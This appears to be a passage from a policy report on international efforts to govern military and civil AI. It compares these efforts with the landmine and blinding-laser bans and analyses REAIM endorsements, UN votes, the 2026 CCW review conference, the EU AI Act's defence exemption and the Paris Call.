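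The case also shows little about states outside the agreement, since the main military powers have joined it. It is better evidence that the CCW can produce a ban when no powerful state badly wants the weapon. The protocol still allows the lasers that armies do want, including rangefinders and lasers that disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

### Do people object to the weapon or to the deaths?

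If a treaty creates a taboo, people should dislike the banned weapon even when it kills no more people than a permitted one. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) tested something close to this in January 2023 with 1,046 Americans on Prolific. Participants read about a conflict in which Japan faced China and Russia, and judged American strikes on a weapons factory. Each participant rated twenty strikes, shown in ten pairs, and chose one from each pair. The strikes varied randomly in target country, weapon, chance of success and number of deaths. The table shows how each change affected approval on a scale from 1 to 5, with other features held constant.

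| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Cluster instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
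| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

People objected both to nuclear weapons and to more deaths. Allison and colleagues call deaths the strongest influence, and participants rated deaths as the most important factor. But switching from conventional to nuclear weapons lowered the approval ratings more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" did.

The experiment cannot fully separate the two motives because it described deaths vaguely. Participants who read that a nuclear strike would kill "some" people may have imagined more victims than those who read the same about a conventional strike. Changing the description to "a massive amount" of deaths lowered approval of conventional strikes by 0.72 points but of nuclear strikes by only 0.30, perhaps because participants had already assumed that a nuclear strike would kill many people. Fear of retaliation is a less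 likely explanation for the differences between weapons, since about 87% expected a significant counterattack whether the strike was conventional or chemical.

A treaty seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a taboo among citizens of a state that hasn't joined it. Americans in the experiment disliked nuclear weapons most, even though their government rejects a ban on them. Most countries have banned cluster munitions, but participants disliked them only slightly. More than two-thirds strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, compared with less than a third for cluster munitions. The experiment did not vary whether participants were told about a treaty, so it can't show whether that information would have changed their minds.

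It did not include landmines or autonomous weapons either. Allison and colleagues suggest that people may accept weapons with AI targeting more readily if they seem precise. The drone experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* is consistent with this, since opposition to the autonomous drone shrank sharply when participants learned that it made fewer mistakes. Because this aversion depends so much on error rates, it is weaker than Americans' aversion to nuclear weapons, and better engineering could remove it.

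### How well the comparison with AI holds

Landmines are easier to check than AI, even without official inspectors. In 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border, and Cambodia replied that the mines were old. A British-based specialist judged from images that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. Researchers have also dated Russian mines from their markings and found orders for mine parts on an Indian government procurement site. An AI system also leaves some traces, such as sales brochures and wreckage, but wreckage may not show whether a person approved the attack.

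The biggest difference between these earlier weapons and military AI is probably their military value. The Ottawa Convention banned a weapon that several armies considered dispensable, and the laser protocol banned one that hardly anyone had. By contrast, armed forces already use loitering munitions and decision-support systems in war and are buying more. In a 2025 memo, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, defended landmines because they save manpower and munitions against a larger enemy, and supporters of autonomous weapons make much the same argument. Limits that require armies to give up little, such as training operators or keeping an off-switch, may follow the laser precedent better than a ban on the weapons themselves.

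Mines also have no civilian use, so a government can close the factories without harming its economy. No government would give up image recognition or language models, which civilians also use. Lasers are closer to AI because surgeons, surveyors and soldiers all use them, and the CCW's parties banned one purpose without banning the technology. States could similarly ban weapons that select people as targets without banning the software that recognises people in photographs. However, people can use civilian technology to bring back a banned weapon quickly. Ukrainian volunteers raised money online in 2024 to make 10,000 anti-personnel mines with 3D printers, and adapting software could be even faster.

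Victims were central to the campaign against landmines. Children and farmers lost limbs years after wars had ended, and survivors spoke at diplomatic meetings. People killed by an army using AI usually die from an ordinary bomb or drone, and their families may never learn what part software played. Campaigners can still win without many victims, as they did against blinding lasers, because the idea of deliberately blinding people was repellent enough. A machine that hunts people might provoke a similar reaction, but software that ranks targets for an officer probably would not.

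The Ottawa Convention partly limits how an object is used. This weakens the most common objection to comparing it with AI agreements, which is that a mine is an object, while AI is software that an army can use in many ways. A Claymore mine, which fires fragments in one direction, is legal under the convention if a soldier sets it off and illegal if a victim does so by walking into a tripwire. South Korea says it makes its Claymores only for soldiers to trigger, while Russia's MOB mine can work either way. A rule that a person must approve every attack by a drone would make much the same distinction, but it would be harder to enforce because a deminer can find a tripwire but not a setting in a drone's software.

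The treaty also has an advantage over the Political Declaration because its ban does not depend on a weapon's accuracy. The Russian engineers who designed the POM-3 claimed that its sensor could tell a soldier's footsteps from a civilian's. Even if that were true, no treaty member could use the POM-3 as a mine that its victims set off. The Declaration asks for "appropriate" care and testing, so a more discriminating sensor would make the same weapon easier to justify.

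The comparison therefore works best for a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, which states were still discussing at the CCW in 2026. Such a treaty might reduce exports and deter some companies even if the main military powers stayed out. The landmine record gives much less reason to expect that a state outside the treaty would not use the weapons in a major war, or that its neighbours would keep their promise once they felt threatened. None of the three weapons is a close precedent for decision-support systems, which have no distinctive victims and share most of their technology with civilian software.

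## Endorsements and votes on military AI, 2023 to 2026

The commitments on military AI are less than four years old, so it is too early to look for large effects on what armies own. States have had almost thirty years to react to the landmine treaty. But governments have taken public positions on military AI many times since 2023, and these show whether support is growing and whether states that back one text also back the next.

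### Endorsements

| Date | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | More than 50 | In | In |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration, revised text | About 30 | In | Out |
| September 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | More than 60 | In | Out |
| 5 February 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña, at the close | 35 | Out | Out |
| 26 February 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | 40 | Out | Out |
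| Later in 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | 45 | Out | Out |
| 2026 | Political Declaration | 60 | Unclear | Out |

The number of states endorsing the Political Declaration rose from about thirty in November 2023 to sixty in 2026, by Horowitz's count. The US commitment to it is much less clear. Under President Trump, the United States has not endorsed the A Coruña document and has voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one a year earlier. Neither step cancels its endorsement of the Declaration. But a government can stop acting on a non-binding promise without announcing its withdrawal, so the sixty may include states that no longer take the Declaration seriously.

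REAIM has lost support. Of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit, only 35 had signed the declaration by the close, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45. At least sixteen of the states that endorsed the Seoul document are not on it.

Support fell even though the drafters had left out several ambitious ideas. According to RSIS, the text includes only two of an expert commission's five core recommendations. The drafters omitted the nuclear agreement, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help states build their knowledge. RSIS thinks governments were wary of paying for new bodies.

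Attendees and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland, as well as disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of big technology companies. It also thinks the summit lost momentum when the organisers postponed it from 2025. A UN researcher described unease about concrete policies, which may also have kept some states away. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

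The Netherlands signed this document, whose twenty principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and training. They also include sharing information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". An army gives up little by accepting any of these, so the prisoner's dilemma fits the document poorly.

The wording probably did not deter the ten late signatories either, since they accepted it unchanged. Some may have needed approval from their governments first. The remarks about transatlantic relations are the most specific explanation on record for why the other states never signed. If those remarks are right, the document lost some support over a dispute that had little to do with AI.

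Spain's list is mostly European. It includes 22 of the European Union's 27 members and 24 of NATO's 32, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia and a few states from Africa, Latin America and elsewhere in Asia. The missing EU members are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All but Slovakia have also left the landmine treaty. They may be wary of any limits on weapons while they feel threatened by Russia, or unwilling to sign something that the United States, their main protector, has refused to sign. Fear of Russia cannot be the whole explanation, because Finland and Ukraine both signed.

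### Votes in the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on these subjects are non-binding. States vote first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and some weeks later in the full Assembly. Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, have led one on military AI in general since 2024. Where the table gives three numbers, they are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

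| Vote | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, committee | 164–5–8 | No resolution |
| 2023, Assembly | 152 in favour | No resolution |
| 2024, committee | 161–3–13 | Adopted |
| 2024, Assembly | 166–3–15 | Adopted |
| 2025, committee | 156–5–8 | 163–5–5 |
| 2025, Assembly | 164–6–7 | 167–5–5 |
| 2026, committee | 163 in favour | Adopted |

Support for the autonomous weapons resolution has hardly changed. In the UN First Committee's first vote, 164 states were in favour, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In its fourth, in autumn 2026, 163 were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

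The changes in between partly reflect which states were present to vote. Klare reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that support rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the full Assembly in 2024. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the increase to yes votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. None of these states is a major developer of autonomous weapons, so a difference of five or ten votes from one year to the next means little.

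The military AI resolution also received 163 votes in committee, in 2025, according to Bjertén and Varella's (2025) *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, though Klare's (2025) *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 166. The South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* reports that the resolution was adopted again in autumn 2026.

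The states that withheld support are more informative than the vote totals. The next table shows the positions of some of them on autonomous weapons, based on the committee vote in 2023 and the Assembly votes in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 names come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and the 2025 names from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. "No objection" means a state voted in favour or did not vote.

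| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Belarus | Against | Against | Against |
| China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| United States | No objection | No objection | Against |
| Argentina | No objection | No objection | Abstained |
| India | Against | Abstained | No objection |
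| Poland | No objection | Abstained | Abstained |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Ukraine | No objection | Abstained | No objection |

In both 2023 and 2025, thirteen states voted against the resolution or abstained. Eight states did so both times: Russia, Belarus, China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. A government's first position therefore predicted its later one fairly well, and most of the early doubters still did not support the resolution.

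India is the most important exception. It first opposed the resolution, then abstained, and then raised no objection. This shift is consistent with a spreading norm, but the text also changed. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York, outside the CCW. The 2025 version ordered no further talks there and mainly urged the CCW's parties to finish their own work, which Stop Killer Robots complains about in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). A government that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto, could accept this version more easily.

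The United States moved the other way, voting in 2025 against the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI. The military AI resolution asked states only to exchange views in Geneva for three days, but the US delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" to control a critical technology and American forces.

AI was probably not the main reason for the American change. Bjertén and Varella report that the United States also forced votes on resolutions about outer space, disarmament and development, and environmental standards in arms control, which states had previously adopted without a vote, and then voted against them. Because it opposed texts on so many subjects, it was probably objecting to the UN's role as well as to the subject of each text. Israel and Argentina hardened their positions on autonomous weapons in the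 same year, so some of the changes may have more to do with relations with the United States than with the weapons.

In its explanation, the United States rejected the idea that the UN should set any standards for military AI, but did not dispute particular standards such as testing or human responsibility. By contrast, governments outside the landmine treaty acknowledge the norm when they claim special security needs.

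States can oppose a commitment proposed by others even when they have already made a similar one themselves. In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by Mexico, that demanded human control over nuclear command and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise together, as had the American and Chinese leaders in 2024. All three Western powers voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Israel and North Korea. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained.

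The wording may partly explain this opposition. The demand covered whole command systems, not just the decision to launch, and it applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear-armed states resist when others press it on them. But if these states reject an Assembly demand so close to what they have already promised, they are unlikely to accept its demands about weapons they still want to develop.

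Many states vote yes in the Assembly partly because doing so has few consequences for them. At least 120 of the states that voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in December 2025 have not endorsed the A Coruña document, though many of them did not attend the summit. On the day of that vote, 159 states also voted for a resolution supporting the landmine treaty, while five of the treaty's members were preparing to leave it.

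Sponsoring a resolution takes slightly more effort, and fewer states do so now than in 2023. Austria's resolution had 42 co-sponsors that year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024), then 27 in 2024 and 30 in 2025.

### The CCW Review Conference of November 2026

From 16 to 21 November 2026, the CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group preparing for the meeting agreed on a text in September, and the foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the group, called the agreement an important step. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the text as heavily watered down.

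Løvold also gives the most detailed account of the November conference. Løvold's employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts support the main points, including one from Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, whom Deen (2026) quotes in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the most ambitious plan, which was to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. About a dozen states supported that deadline. A clear majority backed a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol to the convention by 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

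Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning because it objected to the European Union's right to speak. The parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the week in informal meetings. Over the last two days, the majority made repeated concessions to keep Russia and the United States on board.

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
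| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
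| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

The talks ended just before 5:00, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide afterward whether to make it binding, and any one of them will be able to refuse.

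By two in the morning, the majority had already stopped insisting that the result be legally binding. That concession was more important than the word "negotiate", although Russia's objection to the word attracted most of the attention afterwards. Diplomats can draft the same clauses whether they are told to negotiate or to elaborate. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" also matters more, because a state can now argue that a document with neither would fulfil the mandate.

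Russia and the United States resisted in different ways. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Løvold blames both for weakening the text during the week, but attributes the last objections to Russia alone. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing any negotiations. Because Russia refused, it is unclear whether the United States would have blocked the majority by itself. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent.

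The positions of Britain, France, Germany and China are harder to establish. None of them joined the seven states that proposed the one-year deadline, and neither Løvold nor JURIST names any of them as blocking the final text. But delegates negotiated behind closed doors, so a government with doubts could have kept quiet and let Russia object. Their earlier choices give some indication of their views. Britain, France and Germany endorsed the A Coruña document, and none of them opposed the autonomous weapons resolution or abstained on it in the votes listed above. China abstained each time and did not endorse the document.

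Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but conceded that it could be seen as falling short. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

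The expert group's mandate has advanced somewhat, from preparing "elements" of an instrument to producing the instrument itself. But the parties have committed only to more drafting, and the veto that weakened the mandate will also apply to the instrument.

### A spreading norm, a stalled one or two blocs?

The Political Declaration and the Seoul document came close to Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of about 65 states, but the A Coruña document is well short of it. The 98 states in the treaty camp are about half of the UN's members, but some are only open to negotiations, and none has yet had to give up a weapon.

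The record is worse for the two states that matter most, the United States and China. Both endorsed REAIM at first but later stopped, so their early endorsement was a poor guide to their later behaviour.

The United States wrote the Political Declaration, recruited other states to it and voted for the first UN resolution on military AI. After a change of president, it voted against the next resolution. The Declaration evidently did not deter the new government from changing course. In the Reuters and RSIS accounts of A Coruña, other governments mostly appear hesitant, not critical of Washington for staying away. This suggests that these documents may not have become norms.

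The strongest evidence that a shared commitment has influenced global texts is the UN resolution on military AI. RSIS describes it as a way for the Netherlands and South Korea to bring ideas from REAIM to a wider group of states, and more than 120 states that have not endorsed the A Coruña document voted for it in 2025. The resolution also led to talks in Geneva in 2026, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats as a new forum for norms on military AI. However, the Netherlands and South Korea were promoting their own ideas, so the influence would be clearer if a state that had rejected REAIM began to use its wording.

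When opponents of a treaty do use similar language, they use it to resist new rules. Russia's claim that existing humanitarian law is sufficient resembles the Political Declaration's premise that states need help applying the law they already have. The United States argued for voluntary norms in Geneva nine months after declining to endorse those in the A Coruña document. This gives some support to campaigners who feared that the Declaration would become an argument against a treaty, though Russia could have blocked a treaty without that argument.

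States do not divide neatly into two rival blocs either. The United States and Russia are adversaries, but they opposed the same resolutions in 2025 and wanted similar changes in Geneva. China abstained on autonomous weapons but neither opposed nor abstained on the 2025 resolution on military AI. Turkey endorsed the A Coruña document but has abstained in every vote on autonomous weapons. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, also endorsed the document, and told the Geneva conference that the convention's credibility depended on what the conference decided.

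The states that want rules are divided. Only eight of the 31 sponsors of the 2025 autonomous weapons resolution, counting Austria, appear on Spain's list of A Coruña endorsers. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand helped lead the push for a treaty but are not on the list. Many of the other sponsors are small states with few military AI programmes to regulate, while the A Coruña endorsers include most NATO members. Some treaty supporters may also see voluntary documents as a poor substitute for law. These states form at least two overlapping groups, one that wants a treaty and another that wants guidance for armies that use AI, and several major military powers belong to neither.

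The record looks most like a stalled norm. Nearly every government has agreed since 2023 that military AI deserves discussion. But support for practical commitments stopped growing after 2024, and the attempt to turn majority support into law failed in Geneva. A few more years of similar votes would not change this assessment, because the resolutions already pass by huge margins.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would be a better test. Rauf says the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to take this route, which produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Rauf expects the decision to depend on whether the drafting in 2027 and 2028 achieves anything. Governments would then have to choose between a treaty without Russia and the United States and no treaty. Some of the 98 might well decline to join, particularly those that rely on American protection.

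## Civil AI rules and the exclusion of the military

Governments have gone further with rules for civil AI than for military AI. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has drawn up a treaty. Lawmakers adopted both within seven months of the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. If the declaration helped produce them, they would be the best examples so far of a shared commitment shaping global rules.

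### From declarations to binding rules

The treaty has the clearest written link to Bletchley. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) writes that the negotiators took the AI Act and the G7's guidelines for AI developers "into account" and were "inspired by elements of" the Bletchley Declaration. But it does not attribute any specific provision to the declaration, and the project grew out of a paper from December 2021, almost two years before the summit.

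Another non-binding text influenced the treaty more clearly. The treaty's definition of an AI system comes from one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted on 8 November 2023. The drafters say they chose it partly so that different countries' rules would use the same terms. A shared definition makes laws easier to compare, but it does not require anyone to make AI safer.

The treaty's duties are also flexible. Governments must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so they can comply by keeping laws they already have. This creates the same selection effect as in the Political Declaration.

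The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the Bletchley summit, so the summit cannot have been its origin. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes how the Parliament and the member states later added the chapter closest to the summit's concerns, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. But the Parliament had already voted for rules on such models in June 2023, before the summit. The summit may have made the final deal that December easier to reach, but the order of events does not show that it did.

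Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain hosted the summit and built its institute out of an existing taskforce, so the institute and the Bletchley Declaration both came from the same British policy. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to encourage cooperation between such institutes. Canada opened one that November but had announced its funding in April, before the summit, so Seoul probably did more to connect the institutes than to create them.

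The best evidence of a causal link concerns companies. In Seoul, sixteen AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how they would measure severe risks and when they would hold a model back. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google did so a few days before Seoul, so the promise did not cause those. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline, so the promise probably played a part.

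In September 2025, California made part of the Seoul promise law by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. According to the law's opening findings, major developers already published them voluntarily, but their reporting was uneven. The Seoul promise thus helped establish a practice that legislators then made compulsory, though this does not show whether the frameworks changed what companies built.

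### Does EU law spread?

The EU can also influence outsiders through the size of its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that wants to sell to Europeans has to follow EU rules, and if making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, it may follow those rules everywhere. It may then ask its own government to impose them on its competitors. Governments may also copy EU law for their own reasons. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the Act positions Europe "to play a leading role globally", but this states an ambition and doesn't show that the rules have spread.

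Companies do not usually redesign their products to meet rules that are not yet in force. The AI Act's main duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027. In July 2026, the EU postponed the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

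The dates were changed partly because technical standards were missing. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023, but they missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. European Parliament Research reports that the first standard appeared only in October 2026 and covers quality management. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, also cites delays in setting up national authorities.

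Competitiveness was another motive. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the member governments present the revision as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". That sounds somewhat like the regulation-sacrifice argument, although the revised law is supposed to protect people as well as the original did. The revision softened some duties, including one to ensure that staff understand AI, but it also banned AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok. The Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

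Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo also thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If that is right, other governments may be more likely to copy the postponement than the rules.

Because of the delay, nobody can yet tell whether the European market will lead companies to adopt the high-risk rules worldwide, so the Brussels effect has not been disproved. A government could still copy the text before the rules apply. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the EU's in placing extra duties on "high-impact" systems. But Korean legislators had been debating AI bills for years, and their law took effect before the European rules it resembles, so any design they borrowed from the EU had not yet been tried in practice.

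The rules for general-purpose models provide a fairer test because they have applied since August 2025. There are no official standards for these models either, so the Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice they can use to show compliance with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Google did not sign the Paris Call, a declaration with no legal force, when France launched it a year later. This suggests that a company may sign a code to help secure access to a large market even when it will not sign a political declaration, though Google may have had other objections to the Paris text. The code's effect is also unclear, because most of these companies already had safety frameworks.

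### The Paris Call and the UN's one-year deadline

The newest declarations about civil AI are more specific than the New Delhi one, and fewer states have signed them. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, has the support of leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission, but neither the United States nor China signed it. The leaders want to require companies to test the most capable ("frontier") models before release, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify them, and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

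Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

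*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Two months of diplomacy did not make the promises stricter. The September leaders asked for mandatory testing, while the companies in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The companies made a firmer promise to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing warnings about serious incidents. They set no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

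Only five of the twenty countries behind the September call also appear on the Paris list. Companies also had to accept the Paris text, which may explain some of its softer wording. The governments' published versions differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits it.

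The Paris Call shows that civil declarations build on one another. It credits the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process and the September call with laying the groundwork for cooperation. But these declarations have mostly influenced governments and companies that already wanted some rules. The Paris Call contains nothing about military use.

The United Nations could bring in more outsiders. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked its members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

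The timetable looks optimistic. The United States opposed even a UN resolution to discuss military AI because it feared a global regime. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that President Trump brought together leading executives in September, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so someone else would have to secure the international agreement.

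The Barbados summit's Call to Action also urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. A framework that offered access to computing power as well as safety rules might attract more of the states at the summit, but their support would not necessarily make it more attractive to the United States or China.

According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the line between civilian and military uses of AI was blurring. He still asked for separate agreements, a framework for frontier AI and a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Three days earlier, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had failed to agree to negotiate such a treaty.

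### How civil law leaves out armed forces

The AI Act treats a system differently depending on its purpose. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) quotes Article 2(3), which exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of who sells or uses the system, so a private contractor gets the same exemption as an army. Recital 24, part of the Act's official statement of reasons, deals with mixed cases. The German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces the end of this recital.

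| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company makes targeting software only for an army | No |
| An army uses a civil system, with or without modifying it | Not to the army's use, though it still covers the company's civil sales |
| A company sells one system to both an army and the police | Yes, because of the police use, but the army's own use remains exempt |
| Someone uses an army's system for civil purposes, such as disaster relief | Yes, to the civil use |

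The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* page gives the official reasons for excluding defence. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Defence policy is also subject to public international law, which is "the more appropriate legal framework" according to the recital. The Commission's original 2021 proposal already excluded systems made only for military purposes, so governments did not have to push for that exclusion.

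Member states did have to fight for the national security exclusion. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the national security exception to EU law covered only what governments did themselves. If a government required private companies to help, EU rules could still apply. According to Verfassungsblog, member states responded in 2021 by trying to put a broader exception, covering companies too, into a privacy law. That law stalled, but they got almost the same wording into the AI Act near the end of the negotiations. Their main concern seems to have been keeping the court and the Commission out of national security decisions, whether or not AI was involved.

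Civil rights groups fear that governments will stretch the exception to cover work such as border control. That would be easier because EU countries do not share a definition of national security, and because the court's distinction between national security and ordinary public security is hard to apply when a company is designing a product.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not cover national defence, so an army's drone falls entirely outside it. The European Commission (2025) attributes this to the organisation's 1949 statute, which excludes defence from its work. The treaty also exempts national security activities, such as an intelligence agency's use of surveillance software, but on the understanding that they respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the security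 exemption as a blanket one.

South Korea's law also exempts AI used only for defence or national security, even though the country helped found REAIM and presumably does not object in principle to rules for military AI. Governments seem to want such rules to come from defence ministries or international negotiations, where they have more control over the result.

### Could civil standards still reach armies?

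The law itself offers little prospect of that. The AI Act leaves military AI to international law, which for autonomous weapons mostly means the CCW. Each organisation had an understandable reason for leaving the subject to another, but it has ended up with the one least able to act, because the CCW decides by consensus.

Commerce may be a better route for civil AI rules to influence the military. Verfassungsblog points out that commercial suppliers often develop useful AI before armed forces adopt it. A company that sells to both civilian and military customers might have to make one version that complies with the AI Act and another for national security customers. Because making two versions could be unprofitable, the company might sell everyone the compliant one. Armed forces would then get better-tested software without having made any commitment, through a kind of Brussels effect inside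 the company.

That argument works best for general tools, such as software that translates documents or plans deliveries. Targeting software has no close civilian equivalent, and defence ministries can often afford a separate version. An army may also modify a civil system, including by removing safeguards that would hinder military use. Even full compliance with the civil rules would not settle whether a person must approve each attack, because the AI Act was not written for weapons.

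EU data protection law could reach some security uses that the AI Act does not. Verfassungsblog argues that it can still apply if, for example, an internet provider first collected the personal data that a system uses. But it does not cover systems that process only the data of people outside the EU, so it would do little to protect people in a foreign war zone.

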